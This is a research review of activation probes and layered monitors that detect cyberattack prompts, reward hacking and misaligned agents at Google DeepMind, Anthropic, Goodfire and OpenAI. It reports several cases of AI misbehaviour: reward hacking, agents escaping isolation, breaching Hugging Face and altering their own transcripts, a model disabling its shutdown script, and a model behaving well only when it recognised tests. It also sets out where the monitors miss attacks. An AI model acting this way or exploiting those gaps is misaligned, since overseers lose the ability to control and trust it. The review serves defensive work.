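The MultiMax probe scores every token in several learned ways, takes the highest score any token gets in each way, and adds these up. Because it doesn't average across tokens, ordinary text can't dilute a harmful passage, but a long prompt has more chances to contain a stray high score. If one ordinary token in a million scores high enough to raise an alarm, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

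The probe selected for further experiments calculates a weighted average of the token scores in each window of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest average. With equal weights, a stray token that scores 10 among nine that score −1 gives an average of 0.1, while ten tokens that each score 5 give an average of 5. Ranking by the single highest token score would have put the stray token above the ten-token passage.

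| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
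| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The better design largely solved the problem of long prompts, without training on any. It helped much less with disguised attacks and with conversations that become malicious gradually, where there may be no ten-token passage that looks bad by itself. Flash did better on both, though it also missed a fifth of the disguised attacks. On short, undisguised attacks, Flash and the selected probe each missed 8.6%.

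The paper's overall error rates, 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Flash, don't show these failures. They are weighted averages in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. That weighting is reasonable for a product where almost every prompt is harmless, but a reader could easily misread 2.64% as meaning that the probe catches about 97% of attacks.

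Some of the test sets were also small. The published false alarm rates for harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so there were probably 61 of these conversations. If so, the selected probe flagged 7 and Flash flagged 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe from 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest error on separate validation data. This reduced the test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points, and in a typical case by only 0.3. Changing the design reduced the typical error more, from 6.4% for the averaging linear probe to 2.5% for the best design. They also had an automated system, AlphaEvolve, write and test about 2,500 designs. It produced a design similar to MultiMax without being given the idea, but its best probe was not significantly better than their own.

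### Adding a language model for the doubtful cases

A cascade relies on the probe when its score is clearly high or low, and sends only prompts with middling scores to a language model. It can make fewer mistakes than the probe or the language model alone. Suppose the probe gives clearly high or low scores to 90 out of 100 prompts. It misclassifies one of those 90, and the language model would misclassify three. On the other ten, the probe would misclassify four and the language model one. The cascade then makes two mistakes, compared with five for the probe alone and four for the language model alone.

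With Gemini, sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone. In one comparison, a cascade outperformed Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its inference cost. The error bars of most combinations overlap, so the uncertainty is large. Kramár and colleagues also chose the best combinations by varying the thresholds and comparing results on the test data, which slightly overstates the performance of those combinations.

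The middle band also makes the cascade less sensitive to rounding differences between runs, because a prompt whose score shifts slightly within the band still gets the same second check. But an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches the language model, which limits how well a cascade can catch disguised attacks.

Kramár and colleagues say that these findings informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates come from offline tests of the designs, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the probes work in the service. The test data included real coding traffic, which makes the false alarm rates more realistic than they would be with invented prompts. The attack sets are less realistic because the researchers generated or assembled them, and real attackers may behave differently.

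### Anthropic's classifiers and high-stakes probes

Anthropic developed a similar approach for its Claude models. Kramár and colleagues describe a 2025 version by Cunningham, Peng and others that trains a linear probe on average scores, then uses a moving average when the probe is in service:

*moving average = ½ × score of this token + ½ × previous moving average*

The final score is the highest value the moving average reaches. Token scores of 0, 8, 8 and 0 give moving averages of 0, 4, 6 and 3, so the final score is 6. With a single 8 among zeros, the final score would be only 4. Like the ten-token windows, this method favours sustained passages over stray tokens.

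When Kramár and colleagues tried this design on Gemini, it missed only 1.7% of long attacks and 5.4% of multi-turn attacks. But it also flagged 13.6% of long ordinary prompts and 75% of harmless security conversations, far too many for a product. Anthropic's classifiers may not have the same problem, because Anthropic uses them on a different subject.

Cunningham and colleagues also combined their probe with a language model. According to Kramár and colleagues, this kept most of the language model's accuracy and used little more compute than the probe alone. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*, a research digest, compares Anthropic's 2026 successor with the Gemini probes. Anthropic's system reads every layer instead of one and classifies the whole exchange, including the reply. It looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it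 did well when testers tried to get past it. The Gemini probes look for cyberattacks, a harder subject according to the digest, so Anthropic's stronger result may owe as much to the subject as to the design.

Reading the reply helps when an innocent-looking question leads to a dangerous answer. Kramár and colleagues list probes on model outputs as future work.

McKenzie and colleagues (2025) applied probes to a broader concept, high-stakes interactions. A flag doesn't imply wrongdoing, since a nurse checking a dose is also in a high-stakes situation. It is most useful for deciding which conversations should get a more compute-intensive check, and McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes as the first stage of a cascade. They also introduced the sliding window of scores that the selected Gemini probe adapts. Duan found that after finetuning, this kind of probe missed more cases at the same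 false alarm rate, so developers have to recheck it.

### What monitoring costs

The Gemini probes are more complicated than a single dot product, but Kramár and colleagues estimate that they use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language-model classifier.

Monitors not built on activations can be expensive enough to discourage their use. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, cite Anthropic's finding that its real-time "constitutional classifiers", which check outputs for policy violations, can add over 20% to the cost of running a model. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) aimed to make these classifiers cheaper by reusing activations the model had already computed.

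Most of the remaining work comes after a probe raises an alarm. At the selected Gemini probe's false alarm rate of 0.7%, one million short ordinary prompts would produce about 7,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take a person about 233 hours. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% report burnout. A second automated check is therefore nearly essential for any probe on a popular product, even one with a low error rate.

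### Catching models that cheat

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what was intended, for example by exploiting a bug in the grader. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50–96% of attempts by three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks for AI agents.

Goodfire's researchers used the difference of means on simple, synthetic code examples to find a direction for reward hacking. To see what it represented, they looked for the internet texts that scored highest on it. One described computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use. Another described a neural network that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, but cheated by hiding information in the maps. Neither text resembles the code used to find the direction, so the direction seems to represent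 something broader than a particular bug or programming trick.

However, these texts only describe cheating, so an alarm based on the direction might go off when an agent reports a flaw in a test or discusses the problem with a user. The word "fake" in the J-lens readout is ambiguous in the same way. Testing for this would require examples of agents that notice a shortcut and decline to take it.

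Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that monitors reading the model's written reasoning had missed, and that the probes worked well on data unlike the examples used to fit them. The significance of these results depends on what counts as a hack. Goodfire's description includes copying a solution from memory against instructions, which is clearly cheating, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. An agent might guess that hidden tests exist and write more careful code as a result. If the labels count that as hacking, a probe could do well partly by detecting awareness of tests.

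The high rate of hacking also inflates some measures. When 96% of attempts are hacks, a monitor that flags every attempt is right 96% of the time.

Goodfire sells interpretability software, including a version for language models, so it has a commercial interest in these results, and independent tests would be especially valuable. Still, there is a need for some kind of cheap monitor. Goodfire notes that a recent Anthropic investigation into cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts, which would be nearly a trillion tokens at 2,000 tokens each.

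Goodfire proposes using the probes to pause training runs when a model starts to cheat, and to find faulty training environments. Pausing a run requires fairly reliable individual alarms, but averages can reveal a faulty environment even if many single readings are wrong. For example, if 80% of attempts in one environment score high and only 10% do elsewhere, a developer has good reason to inspect that environment. Training a model to lower a probe's score can make the probe less reliable, because the model may learn to lower the score without changing its behaviour.

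### Probes on OpenAI's own agents

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a monitoring system with four automated layers, followed by human responders. The first layer, "Layer 0", consists of activation probes. The next three are a language model that reviews the agent's conversation, an agent that investigates suspicious cases, and a further automated investigation.

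According to the Diario TI news report *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic the probes don't flag.

This sample is more useful for measuring misses than for preventing them. If the probes miss 100 exchanges out of a million unflagged ones, the reviewer will see about five of them, enough to suggest that the probes have a gap, but the other 95 will go through. Repeated behaviour is easier to find. If the system samples each exchange independently, an agent that repeats a behaviour the probes miss has about a 51% chance of at least one review after 14 exchanges and a 90% chance after 45, though the reviewer still has to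 recognise the behaviour.

OpenAI doesn't use the probes on frontier reinforcement learning runs or internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. It sends both straight to the more expensive language-model reviewer. The article attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", but doesn't make clear whether they raise too many false alarms there or have some other problem.

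This also makes it hard to credit the probes with the system's successes. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitors detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. If that was a frontier reinforcement learning run, and such runs already skipped the probes, the system's later layers must have caught it.

OpenAI also replayed the behaviour recorded in the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the replay, its current system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of this reconstruction. The replay tested the whole system on an incident OpenAI already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how well the probes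 would detect a new attack.

### The Hugging Face investigation

According to Diario TI, OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active during the internal cybersecurity evaluations in which the July incident began. The published findings on the incident probably didn't rely on activation readings. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched the 91-page report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and OpenAI's 51-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of them. A word search can't rule out unpublished measurements.

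The investigators relied instead on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote, including their reasoning, and on messages the agents had left for one another. But METR found that agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small, successful alterations. It couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

Investigators might have gained a second source of evidence by running the transcripts through the model again and reading its activations at each step. However, Henry reports that METR had no way to query the main model involved, and that OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either. Another model could have processed the transcripts, as GLM-4.7-Flash did in the AgentDecept benchmark, but its activations would have shown how that model represented the events, rather than how the original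 model did. Replaying an altered transcript would also have reproduced the alteration, a problem that activations recorded during the incident would have avoided.

Even with a recording, monitoring would have required a probe that worked on hundreds of agents acting over long periods. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team saying that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. Nobody appears to have tried activation monitoring in this incident, so it counts as neither a success nor a failure for the method.

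### Why Google DeepMind narrowed its aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned to specific safety problems on which it could measure progress. Nanda (2025) gave the same reasons for his team's decision in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team considers complete reverse-engineering far out of reach, but doesn't rule out that it could succeed with enough time.

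Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found none. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers then subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, and the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Disturbing a model can cause bad behaviour by itself, so interpreting this figure requires a comparison with other vectors of the same size. Still, researchers were able to reveal a problem with the tests using a single direction, without a full account of the model.

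Sparse autoencoders did no better than simple steering on this problem, despite the hope that they would supply cleaner directions. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, judging its progress mostly by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features. It now considers relying mostly on this measure a mistake, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable for any practical purpose. It learned more from trying to use the features for tasks such as detecting harmful prompts.

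A practical task can mislead researchers too. For example, the team says a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score very well on a benchmark of such admissions but fail to detect real strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task without achieving the real goal, and to test on different kinds of data.

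It also advises trying simple methods first, including ones that don't use activations. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. A probe would have taken more work and might have added nothing.

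The probes in Gemini and at OpenAI fit this narrower programme. Their success is evidence that some concepts can be read well enough to be useful, but it does little to advance the search for a general inventory of concepts.

Such an inventory would help most with behaviour that nobody has thought to name. The DeepMind team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering such behaviour, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Anthropic used natural language autoencoders for a similar purpose when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Researchers conducting an audit have time to check a surprising reading by other means before acting on it, whereas a monitor that can interrupt a user's conversation has to be right much more quickly.

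One reader of the team's announcement objected to the change of direction, arguing that choosing research for its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, since nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would change the world. The team had already answered a similar objection. It accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and thinks part of the field should continue with it, but believes too many researchers already prefer it.
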